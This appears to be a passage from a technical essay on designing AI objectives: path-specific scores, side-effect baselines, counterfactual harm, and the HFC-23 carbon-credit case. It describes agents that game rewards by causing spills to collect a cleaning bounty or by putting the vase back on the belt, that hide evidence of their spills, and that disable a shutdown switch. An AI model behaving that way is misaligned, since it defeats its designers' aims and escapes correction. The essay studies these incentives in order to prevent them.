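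To score hurrying with the bounty's route cut, the household must combine the spill from hurrying with the cleaning that would have followed from waiting. The result depends on whether the two kinds of spill would happen in the same rounds. The table shows two possible worlds of 100 rounds each.

| Spill after hurrying? | Spill after waiting? | Combined rating | Rounds in world A | Rounds in world B |
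|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| yes | no | −4 | 40 | 50 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| no | no | 0 | 50 | 40 |

In world A, every round that has a spill after waiting also has one after hurrying. In world B, hurrying prevents all of those spills and causes others. The combined rating averages −1 in world A and −2 in world B. We add the 2 that hurrying saves and subtract 0.2 for cleaning, so hurrying scores 0.8 in world A and −0.2 in world B. Waiting scores 0.4 in both. The robot should hurry in world A and wait in world B, but trials give the same results in both worlds, no matter how many the household runs.

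*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, traces this difficulty to the shape of the graph. A variable is a recanting witness if an approved route leads from the cause to it, and both an approved route and a blocked route lead from it to the outcome. The name compares it to a witness who changes their story. In the spill example, the direct route from the spill to the rating uses the spill's value under hurrying, while the route through cleaning uses its value under waiting.

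Experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, even with unlimited data and the power to set every variable. They can if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two variables at once. To prove the first claim, Avin and colleagues construct two models that agree on the result of every possible experiment, even though switching the cause on also switches the effect on in a third of all cases in one model and never in the other.

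Their medical example closely resembles the spill. AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by prompting a remedy, so it is a recanting witness, and no experiment can answer the question. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) later combined the study of such effects with the search for the treatment that best suits each patient.

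Avin and colleagues also show that any path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the cause. The arrow from the robot's choice to the spill leaves the cause, so the household can estimate the score that cuts it by experiment, however it rates the floor. The arrow from the spill to cleaning does not leave the cause, but when the loss and the bounty are separate, the household can treat them as two outcomes. The spill then leads to the loss only by an approved route and to the bounty only by a blocked one, so it is not a recanting witness for either. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models also avoid the problem.

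The same pattern explains why Farquhar and colleagues calculate their multi-step scores in simulation. The agent's position after its first move affects the reward directly, which the PSO allows, and can also affect where the person goes next, which the PSO blocks. Their restatement of the criterion contains a stray "no" that reverses it, but they apply it correctly. But a recanting witness does not always cause trouble in practice. Knocking over the bucket always makes a spill, so the rounds that would have had a spill anyway must be among the rounds with a spill. The household can therefore calculate the score even with a joint rating.

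A more elaborate experiment helps only partly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomization, in which an experimenter changes a variable's value for some of the variables it influences and keeps the original value for the rest. The household could do this by giving the robot a false sensor reading without changing the floor. But the false reading would have to be the one that would have followed from waiting, and nobody knows what that was in a round where the robot hurried.

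The household could send a random reading instead, reporting a spill in 10 per cent of rounds. Hurrying would then score 0.3, and the robot would wait. This objective is usable because the household can measure the score and the robot's choice does not affect the reading. But the objective does not equal the path-specific effect in either world A or world B.

Otherwise the household has to make an assumption, because the trials show only that the score for hurrying lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Assuming that hurrying never prevents a spill rules out world B, so the score is 0.8. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists assumptions of this kind, known as monotonicity, among the ways to narrow down an effect, but labels them separately from trials because no trial can measure them.

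A programmer building a simulator still has to choose between world A and world B, because either one would match every trial. De Lara (2025) points out in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* that even randomized experiments cannot falsify many counterfactual statements. He proposes a way of writing causal models that separates the part experiments can usually test from the part the analyst has to choose. A cautious household might choose the lowest score that fits the trials, in which case the robot waits.

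Impact measures can run into the same problem. Carey notes that penalising the difference between what happened and what would have happened in each individual case requires the same unobservable comparison, while penalising the difference between the two overall distributions does not. Hurrying raises the spill rate from 10 to 50 per cent in both worlds, but it changes whether a spill happens in 40 of 100 rounds in world A and 60 of 100 in world B.

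### Paying the robot to clean up after itself

At step 2, the score does not depend on where the spill came from. A robot that has knocked over a bucket by accident earns 8 for cleaning up, as it would for any other spill. The robot still has no reason to slip on purpose, but an accidental slip leaves it better off, because the spill brings it −4 + 8 = 4 and a dry floor would have brought it nothing. The agent in the ice-cream example gained in a similar way after pushing the person in by mistake.

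This becomes a problem if the household uses actual returns to decide which robots to keep. Suppose a careful robot never slips, while a clumsy one accidentally knocks over the bucket in 20 rounds out of 100, without losing any reward for doing so. The careful robot earns an average of 0.4 per round, and the clumsy one earns 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.12. If the household keeps and copies the robots with the highest returns, it will end up with clumsy robots, although none of them had an incentive to spill. The path-specific score reverses the ranking, with 0.4 for the careful robot and −0.32 for the clumsy one. The household therefore has to use that score to select robots as well as to train them.

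The household could instead give the robot no reward for cleaning up spills it caused. The robot would then lose 2 by cleaning up one of these, so it would leave the spill on the floor. To prevent this, the household also has to penalize the robot by more than 2 for leaving the spill. With a penalty of 3, the robot would clean it up, because it would lose 2 instead of 3.

This combination can even deter a robot that maximizes its ordinary return, without any path-specific score, if the household can tell where spills come from. Let $q$ be the probability that a spill the robot caused passes for an accident. Tipping over the bucket is worth −1 − 4 − 2 = −7 if the household traces the spill to the robot, and 3 if the spill passes for an accident. The expected value is $10q - 7$, which exceeds the 0.4 from waiting only if $q$ is above 0.74. The household therefore has to trace at least 26 per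 cent of these spills. If knocking over the bucket also saves the robot a detour worth 2, the household has to trace at least 56 per cent.

Withholding the bounty for spills the robot caused has drawbacks. The robot gains 10 whenever the household mistakes one of these spills for an accident, so it has an incentive to hide the evidence. A robot that gets the bounty for any spill has no such incentive. Withholding the bounty also does nothing about the bursting pipe unless the household counts a spill the robot could have prevented as one it caused, which requires the household to know what the robot could have done.

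Giving a program the bounty for every repair seems the better choice, since the bounty is only a number used in training, as long as the path-specific score also decides which programs to keep. The household gets its floor cleaned, and the robot has no reason to hide its spills. The case for refusing to pay for self-caused repairs is stronger with a repair firm that collects real money, because the customer would otherwise pay for the firm's mistakes.

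### What the household has to get right

The diagram needs separate nodes for the start of the harm and for its repair. With a single node for the state of the floor, the household can only cut both routes or leave both open. Farquhar and colleagues name the choice of nodes as a difficulty in using PSOs, because it is often unclear how to divide up a real situation. If the robot can also prolong a harm, the diagram needs a node for that as well. Suppose a spill doubles in size while the robot waits, and the bounty, cleaning cost and loss double with it. Cleaning it late brings in 20 − 4 = 16 instead of 8. The gain of 8 exceeds the extra loss of 4, so the robot waits. Setting the bounty by the size of the spill when the robot first sees it would cut this route.

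The diagram must also include every route from the robot's choice to the bounty. Cutting the arrow after the spill makes this easier in one respect, because it covers every way of producing a spill, including those the household has not thought of, such as leaving the bucket where the dog will knock it over. It does not cover routes that avoid that arrow. If a firm trains two robots on their combined earnings, the first can knock over the bucket and the second can clean up. If the household has cut only the route through the first robot's own cleaning, the first robot's score for knocking over the bucket is 2 − 4 + 8 = 6, the same as with the ordinary objective.

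With the joint rating, a harmful default action can bring back the incentive to spill. This cannot happen when the loss and the bounty are separate, because the default then changes the score of every choice by the same amount. Suppose the household uses the joint rating and the default is to tip over the bucket, which costs 1 as in the original example. A spill always follows this default and the robot always cleans it up, so the score takes cleaning as given and counts every spill as cleaned. Tipping over the bucket scores 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, and waiting scores 0.1 × 6 − 2 = −1.4. With waiting as the default, tipping scores −4.2 and waiting scores 0.4. Cutting every route to the spill would avoid the problem, but the household has to leave the route from the choice open for deterrence.

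The household must also control what the robot maximizes. It can do that for a robot it trains, but a repair firm maximizes the money it expects to receive. To give a firm the same incentives, the household would have to take back the net 8 for every spill above the number that would have happened anyway, and pay the firm 8 for every spill below it. With 10 accidental spills expected in 100 rounds, this would give the firm exactly the path-specific score. But nobody can observe that number once the firm is at work, so somebody has to estimate it. If the firm persuaded the household that there would have been 30 spills, it would collect an extra 160 without doing any extra work.

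## The vase on the conveyor belt: choosing what the agent's effects are measured against

Every measure of an agent's effects needs a baseline, such as the number of spills there would have been without the repair firm. A badly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to do harm.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for doing so. Under one kind of penalty, the agent takes the vase off for the reward, then puts it back on the belt, where it falls off the end and breaks.

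The penalty is there to discourage side effects, which are changes to the world that the agent's task does not require. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break anything on the way, but no designer can list everything it ought to leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a general penalty at every step, so that the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

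Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ gives how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ weights this deviation against the task reward.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed what can happen otherwise in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it touches the dish. But once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline may push the dish off the belt to prevent that.

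This behaviour is called interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define it by removing the task reward and leaving only the reward or penalty that the designer added to prevent side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the expected discounted total that a policy $\pi$ then earns from the start, and let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

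$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy. In the restaurant, it does have a reason, because saving the dish reduces the penalty.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to touch the dish. But the vase would have broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run lasts 20 steps and the agent loses 1 from its reward of 50 for every step in which the vase differs from the baseline. If the agent takes the vase off at the first step and leaves it there, it earns 50 − 20 = 30. If it puts the vase back and the vase matches the baseline again after five steps, it earns 50 − 5 = 45. Moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this world, so even a tiny penalty for differing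 from the baseline makes the agent put the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It reverses the order of a manufactured problem, because the agent earns the reward first and then undoes the remedy.

The stepwise inaction baseline is recomputed at each step as the state that would have followed if the agent had kept all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the step when it also collects the reward. After that, the vase would stay off the belt if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving it there and gains nothing by putting it back.

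### How to measure the distance from the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with three deviation measures. One of them, unreachability, measures how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. If the shortest path from state $s$ to state $x$ takes $N$ steps, the reachability $R(s; x)$ is $\gamma^N$, and the penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a baseline state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, so the penalty is about 0.05. If the agent can never return to the baseline state, the penalty is 1. An agent that has broken one vase therefore already has the maximum penalty, and can break a hundred more without increasing it.

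Relative reachability removes this weakness by counting all the states that an action puts out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

The sum runs over every state $x$ in the world, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. If the agent breaks a second vase, it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, so the penalty rises. Turner and colleagues' related measure, attainable utility, uses a set of reward functions instead of states. It compares how much reward the agent could obtain under each function from the current state and from the baseline.

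If the designer uses discounting, a state counts as less reachable the longer the agent needs to get there; otherwise ($\gamma = 1$), it only matters whether the agent can get there at all. The designer can also choose to penalize only losses of reachability or utility, as the formula above does, or to penalize gains as well.

### What the agents did

A simple learning agent trained for 10,000 rounds in each world, choosing fewer of its actions at random as the first 9,000 went on. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 repetitions and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Besides the vase and sushi worlds, there was a third with a box in the agent's way. If the agent takes the short route to the goal, it pushes the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it.

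| World | Score without a penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | relative reachability and attainable utility remove the dish; unreachability does not | all leave the dish alone | all leave the dish alone |
| Vase | 0.98 | all keep the vase safe | most versions put the vase back | all keep the vase safe |
| Box | 0 | only unreachability puts the box in the corner | only unreachability puts the box in the corner | only unreachability puts the box in the corner |

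Unreachability passed the sushi test for the wrong reason. The agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so it always receives the full penalty and gains nothing by interfering with the dish.

With the inaction baseline, the agent kept the vase safe only when the penalty ignored reversible changes. An agent that has taken a vase off the belt can still put it back, so undiscounted relative reachability measures no loss and the agent has nothing to offset. When the same measure also penalized gains in reachability, the agent put the vase back on the belt. One version of attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning.

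The best combinations overall were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In another test, a switch would end the run early unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for reducing reachability or utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. But penalizing every difference also discourages improvements, such as repairs.

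These worlds show clearly which incentives each design creates, but they are weak evidence that such penalties help in general. In the sushi and vase worlds, the agent did well without a penalty, and the penalty caused the bad behaviour. The box world was the only one of the three where a penalty fixed a serious fault. Krakovna and colleagues also chose $\beta$ from eight values using a performance score hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score for a real task would hardly need the penalty. The agents also used a perfect simulator to predict the results of doing nothing, and they tracked reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in much larger environments.

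### Harm that is already on its way

The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo its effects. This stops the agent from undoing good effects, but it is a drawback when the effect is a harm that has not yet happened. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. At the next step the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

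Inaction rollouts partly solve this. At each step, the designer uses a model to project two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the current state and one from the baseline state. Once the agent drops the vase, the vase breaks in the future projected from the current state but not in the other, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it lets go.

A rollout still cannot make an agent clean up after itself. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that walks to the shops. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the broken vase carries a penalty of 5 and closing the door reduces the agent's reward by 1.

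| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, with rollouts | −5 | −5 − 1 = −6 |
| Inaction from the start | −5 | −1 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty of 5 as soon as it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing more. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, the comparison is always with a house the agent never left, where the vase is whole. The agent then loses 1 by closing the door but avoids the penalty of 5.

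For this reason the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start, although the earlier experiments had favoured the stepwise version. This makes offsetting possible again, but a designer can discourage it through the task reward. Instead of giving a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, the designer could give 2.5 for each of the 20 steps in which it is off. With the invented penalty of 1 per step, leaving the vase off the belt earns 20 × 1.5 = 30, and putting it back after five steps earns only 7.5. The penalty for a wet floor worked the same way, because the robot could keep the reward only while the floor stayed dry.

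The inaction baseline could also restart whenever the agent collects a reward. The vase is already off the belt in the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The trip to the shops brings no reward until the agent arrives, so it still has a reason to close the door when it leaves. This works only if rewards are rare and mark a finished job. If the agent were rewarded for every step towards the shops, the baseline would restart soon after it left, with the door still open, and it would lose its reason to close the door.

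Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Spilling coffee in the car would then carry no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they see no easy way to define such defaults for every task. The 2020 paper takes the baseline policy as given and stresses that this policy describes what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good.

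### Whose spill was it?

The choice of baseline determines which spills a repair robot is penalized for. Suppose there is no bounty, and the robot loses 4 after each step that leaves the floor wet when it would be dry in the baseline. It still loses 2 for cleaning. There is a spill on the floor and one step left in the run.

| Baseline | Leak from the pipe | Spill the robot caused earlier |
|---|---|---|
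| Starting state | cleans it | cleans it |
| Inaction from the start | leaves it | cleans it |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves it | leaves it |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for every change, whoever causes it. This works for keeping a floor dry, but not in a sushi restaurant, where customers are supposed to eat the food. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, so it penalizes the robot only for its own spills. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 4 when it causes the spill, but the wet floor then becomes part of the baseline, so later steps don't take into account that the robot caused it.

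With the bounty of 10 restored and a penalty of $p$ instead of 4, tipping over the bucket is worth 6.2 − 0.9$p$ more than waiting under all three baselines, so the penalty deters tipping only if $p$ is above about 6.9. Under the path-specific score in the previous section, a loss of only 4 was enough, even when tipping over the bucket saved the robot a detour, because that score also removed the bounty from the decision.

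The household can get a similar result by measuring the bounty, too, against a baseline. Suppose it pays 10 only if the floor ends up dry and would have been wet in the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, this changes nothing. A floor that the robot has just flooded would stay wet if it did nothing, so the robot collects the full bounty for drying it. With inaction from the start, the robot collects only in the one round in ten when the pipe leaks. If the penalty is 4, causing a spill is then worth

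$$-1 + 0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times (-4 - 2) = -5.6$$

and waiting is worth 0.8. The robot still cleans up a spill it causes by accident, because cleaning costs 2 and leaving the water there costs another 4.

This version of the bounty also works when the pipe is certain to burst unless the robot tightens it. The floor would have ended up wet without the robot, so the robot earns 10 for a dry floor however it achieves one. It nets 10 − 1 = 9 by tightening the pipe and 8 by letting the pipe burst and mopping up.

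The drawback is that when the robot has flooded the floor itself, the household has to know whether the pipe would have leaked in that round. The comparison becomes stranger over a long run, because the baseline is a house in which the robot has stood idle for months. By then the household would probably have bought another robot or called a plumber. A stepwise baseline is far easier to work out because it goes back only one step.

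### When a person is the one harmed

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, apply the same kind of comparison to people. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms somebody if that person would have been better off without it. Their version compares the action $a$ with a chosen default action $\bar a$. In circumstances $x$ and with outcome $y$, the harm is

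$$h(a, x, y) = \int P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}\, dy^*$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the potential response of the outcome to the default action, and $U$ is the person's own utility. The formula uses the actual outcome to infer what would probably have happened under the default, and counts only the cases that would have been better for the person. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit instead of the harm. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default.

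Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A safe treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The default is no treatment, and a patient's utility is 1 for surviving and 0 for dying.

| | Safe treatment | Risky treatment |
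|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

An agent that looks only at survival rates cannot choose between them. Richens and colleagues report that doctors favour the safe treatment, because nobody dies of it. To capture this, they have the agent maximize a harm-penalized utility:

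$$V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) - \lambda\, h(a, x, y)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. With $\lambda = 1$, the safe treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Any positive $\lambda$ favours the safe treatment.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an objective based only on what actually happens cannot reliably avoid needless harm. If a person cares about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default, then for any such objective, some change in the environment will make it favor a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would have been at least as good on average with less harm. The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics in which different actions do the greater harm. The objective has to rank the actions the same way in both, so it is wrong in one of them. The proof does not show how often an agent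 would meet such an environment.

The same fact limits their own measure. The figure of 10 per cent harm for the risky treatment is correct only if the allergy is as common among patients who would have survived untreated as among those who would have died. If everyone with the allergy would have died anyway, the harm is 0, and if they would all have survived, it is 20 per cent. A trial would give the same results in every case, as it did for the two worlds of hurrying robots. For situations like this, Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the largest harm consistent with the data. From survival rates alone, that is 20 per cent for both treatments. An agent using this penalty could distinguish the treatments no better than one that ignored harm, unless it also knew how the drugs work.

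### An agent that injures and then heals

Suppose an agent earns a reward for healing people. It injures someone, lowering that person's utility from 10 to 4, and then heals them completely. The default is to leave the person alone, which keeps their utility at 10. Measured on the final outcome, the harm is max{0, 10 − 10} = 0. The penalty is therefore zero however large $\lambda$ is, and the agent can keep earning reward by injuring and healing people.

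An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* offers a path-specific variant, and one of its examples looks very similar. Bob has 1 dollar. Alice steals $K$ dollars from him through his credit card, and Eve, who feels sorry for him, gives him $K$ dollars. Bob ends up where he started, so the total harm is zero. The path-specific formula calculates the direct harm of the theft by removing the theft while holding Eve's gift fixed. Bob would then have $1 + K$ dollars instead of 1, so the direct harm is $K$.

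The same calculation gives zero harm for the healed patient. If we keep the treatment and remove the injury, a healthy person receives a treatment they don't need, and their utility is still 10. No other choice of paths would change the result, because the formula always subtracts the utility the person actually ended up with, which is already the highest possible. The theft counts as harm only because money is worth having even for somebody who has not been robbed.

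The formula misses the injury because it starts from what happened and switches one route back to the default. If we instead start from the default and let only the injury happen, with no treatment, the person goes from 10 to 4, which gives a harm of 6. This order is closer to Pearl's path-specific effect with the default action as the reference value. For the theft, both orders give $K$ because dollars add up. For repairs that restore something to its original condition, such as healing or mopping, a designer needs to start from the default.

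Richens and colleagues also sketch a version for tasks with many steps, in which the agent is penalized for harm at each step. This version does count the injury as harm. At the moment of injury, the person has 4 instead of 10, a harm of 6, and the later healing does not cancel it. In the spill example, with the household's loss of 4 and a bounty of 10, tipping over the bucket was worth 3 and waiting 0.4. If the measure covers only the household's loss, tipping causes an expected harm of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 at step 1. The robot waits if 3 − 3.6$\lambda$ is less than 0.4, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.72 is enough.

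But this version uses a stepwise baseline, since the default action at each step starts from whatever state the agent has brought about. An agent that injures somebody and walks away incurs the same harm of 6 as one that stays to heal them, so the penalty gives it no reason to heal them. A slow poison incurs no penalty. The victim still feels well when the agent administers it, and by the time they fall ill, they would have fallen ill under the default action too. Their lower utility still counts in the ordinary part of the objective, but the extra weight on harm never applies. Rollouts would detect the poison's harm for the same reason that they detect the falling vase.

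### What the agent ought to have done

If the default is to wait, a robot that lets the pipe burst has done no harm by these definitions, because it did what the default prescribes. If the default is to tighten the pipe, letting it burst causes a harm of 4. Under the ordinary objective, letting it burst is worth 4 and tightening is worth −1, so the robot tightens the pipe if 4 − 4$\lambda$ is less than −1, which means $\lambda$ is above 1.25.

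Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question of whether someone caused harm. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, she has merely failed to benefit him. But if she works in a golf shop and doesn't give him clubs he has already paid for, she has harmed him, because the default is now to hand them over. The same distinction applies between a passer-by who doesn't treat a sick stranger and a doctor who withholds the standard treatment.

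Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can expect. Roughly, an action harms somebody if it leaves them below that level when another action would have left them better off. They also want to separate harming from failing to benefit, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, for instance in cases of euthanasia. The healed patient is also a problem for this account. If the default is ordinary good health, the patient ends up at the default and counts as unharmed. Richens and colleagues make this objection using Bob's refunded money, although their own path-specific formula also fails to count the patient as harmed.

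Choosing which paths to count involves the same kind of judgement. *Counterfactual harm* compares two cases. In the first, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing 2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him and may think that she did not harm him by shooting him. To match those judgements, Richens and colleagues count only the direct path for the theft and every path for the shooting. No formula based only on the causal model could give both answers. Similarly, a diagram of the pipe, the bucket and the floor does not determine whether tightening pipes is part of the household robot's job.

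## Chemical plants paid to destroy a waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, limited the emissions of industrialised countries for the years 2008 to 2012. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and firms in industrialised countries could buy the credit and emit one more tonne themselves. Every credit therefore depended on a baseline, an estimate of how much the project's owner would have emitted without the project.

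Some of the largest projects were at factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Manufacturers produce it by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In a small share of the molecules, the reaction replaces all three and produces HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate 11,700 times as much over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

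### What a tonne of waste gas was worth

Michael Wara, a legal scholar, raised the problem in *Nature* in 2007, when HFC-23 accounted for almost 30 per cent of the credits on the market. He told Marketplace (*Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak*, 2007) that the market was channelling rich countries' money into a single industry. In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008), he worked through the figures for a plant that produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, at a price of €10 per credit.

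| For each tonne of HCFC-22 | Euros |
|---|---|
| Sale of the HCFC-22 | 1,600 |
| Credits for destroying the HFC-23 | 3,510 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | 90 |

The plant earned more than twice as much from its waste as from its product. On these figures, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost about €2,950 and brought in €117,000, or 40 times as much. The household in the spill example could lower its bounty until causing spills was no longer profitable, but a carbon market has one price for all credits, however little they cost to produce.

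Wara found that 19 plants, nearly the whole industry in the developing world, had joined. Based on his figures, destroying all their HFC-23 would cost about €21 million a year and earn credits worth about €830 million.

### From production to credits

A plant's managers decide how much HCFC-22 to make, $Q$, and how to run the reactor, which affects the waste ratio $w$, the tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. The causal influence diagram (CID) is

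$$Q \to G \to X \to K, \qquad w \to G$$

where $G$ is the waste gas, $X$ the amount destroyed and $K$ the income from credits. Sales and costs are further utility nodes. Both decisions reach the credits through the waste gas, so the plant can have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the gas, as the robot has on the spill.

The diagram needs another arrow, from the credits to the emissions of whoever buys them. A plant that makes extra HFC-23 and then destroys it releases almost none of it, just as the robot leaves a clean floor. But if the plant would not otherwise have made the gas, destroying it avoids no emissions, and the extra tonne that a credit lets its buyer emit is a net addition to the atmosphere. Extra HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, and Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) puts its warming effect at 1,810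 times that of carbon dioxide.

The comparison with the robot is an analogy, because nobody trained these firms on a path-specific objective (PSO). The diagram still helps show which links a payment rule does not block.

### Limits set by a plant's own past

The CDM's Executive Board, which regulated the market, knew about the danger early on. It admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and it limited what they could claim. According to UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001*, written by a panel of the UN climate convention that advised the Board, a plant could earn credits only on output up to its highest annual production in those years. The waste ratio that counted could not exceed 3 per cent or the plant's lowest annual ratio in the same period, whichever was lower. If the plant destroyed all its HFC-23, the number of credits was roughly

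$$11{,}700 \times \min(Q, \bar Q) \times \min(w, \bar w)$$

with $\bar Q$ and $\bar w$ as the two limits. Above a limit the baseline is fixed, as in a PSO with a fixed-state baseline, and making more gas earns nothing. Below it, every extra tonne of gas still earns credits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant can make 15,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and once made 10,000. It loses €500 on every tonne beyond what it can sell at a profit. Without a limit, the credits turn that loss into a gain of 3,510 − 90 − 500 = €2,920 per tonne.

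| Tonnes it can sell at a profit | Output without credits | Output with unlimited credits | Output with credits up to 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

In the first row, the limit prevents 5,000 of the 9,000 extra tonnes. The plant still earns 1.4 million credits a year from the remaining 4,000, for destroying gas that would not otherwise have existed. In the second row, the limit removes the reason to overproduce, but the plant earns nothing for destroying the gas from its last 2,000 tonnes. If it vents that gas to save money, the effect on the climate equals that of about 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

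A completely fixed baseline would credit the plant with the gas from 10,000 tonnes, minus what it emitted. Making 6,000 tonnes and destroying all the waste would then earn as many credits as making 10,000, so the plant would have no reason to make the extra 4,000. But it would also earn the same credits if it shut down and its customers bought from a competitor that vented its gas.

Using a firm's own past conduct as the baseline also rewards firms that behaved badly while the baseline was being set. Each extra tonne a plant produced in its best year let it earn a net €3,420 from credits in every later year that it matched that output, for up to 21 years. Wara found that production at the participating plants grew by 50 per cent during the baseline years, against a forecast of 33 per cent. Some of these plants could switch between HCFC-22 and related chemicals, so a quick increase would have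 been fairly easy. But Wara could not tell whether the plants were responding to demand or to the prospect of credits. The Board did not approve the version of the rules with the limits until May 2005, so a plant that inflated its output before then would have had to guess the limits.

The 3 per cent limit was a compromise. DuPont, whose American plant had managed 1.3 per cent, wanted the Board to credit only the best ratio achieved anywhere. The project developers replied that their plants lacked the necessary capacity and could not be expected to match factories in rich countries. Wara finds it suspicious that the participating plants reported an average of 2.99 per cent, almost exactly the limit. This is weak evidence that they were aiming for the limit, because the Board chose 3 per cent as a rough average of what such plants reported. The individual ratios also ranged from 1.64 to 5.44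 per cent, a wider spread than one would expect if every plant had been aiming for 3.

### What the plants did under the limits

Better evidence came from the monitoring reports that plants had to file to receive credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. A year earlier, the campaign group CDM Watch had used the same kind of data to ask for stricter rules. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) covers 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports, and describes what individual plants did.

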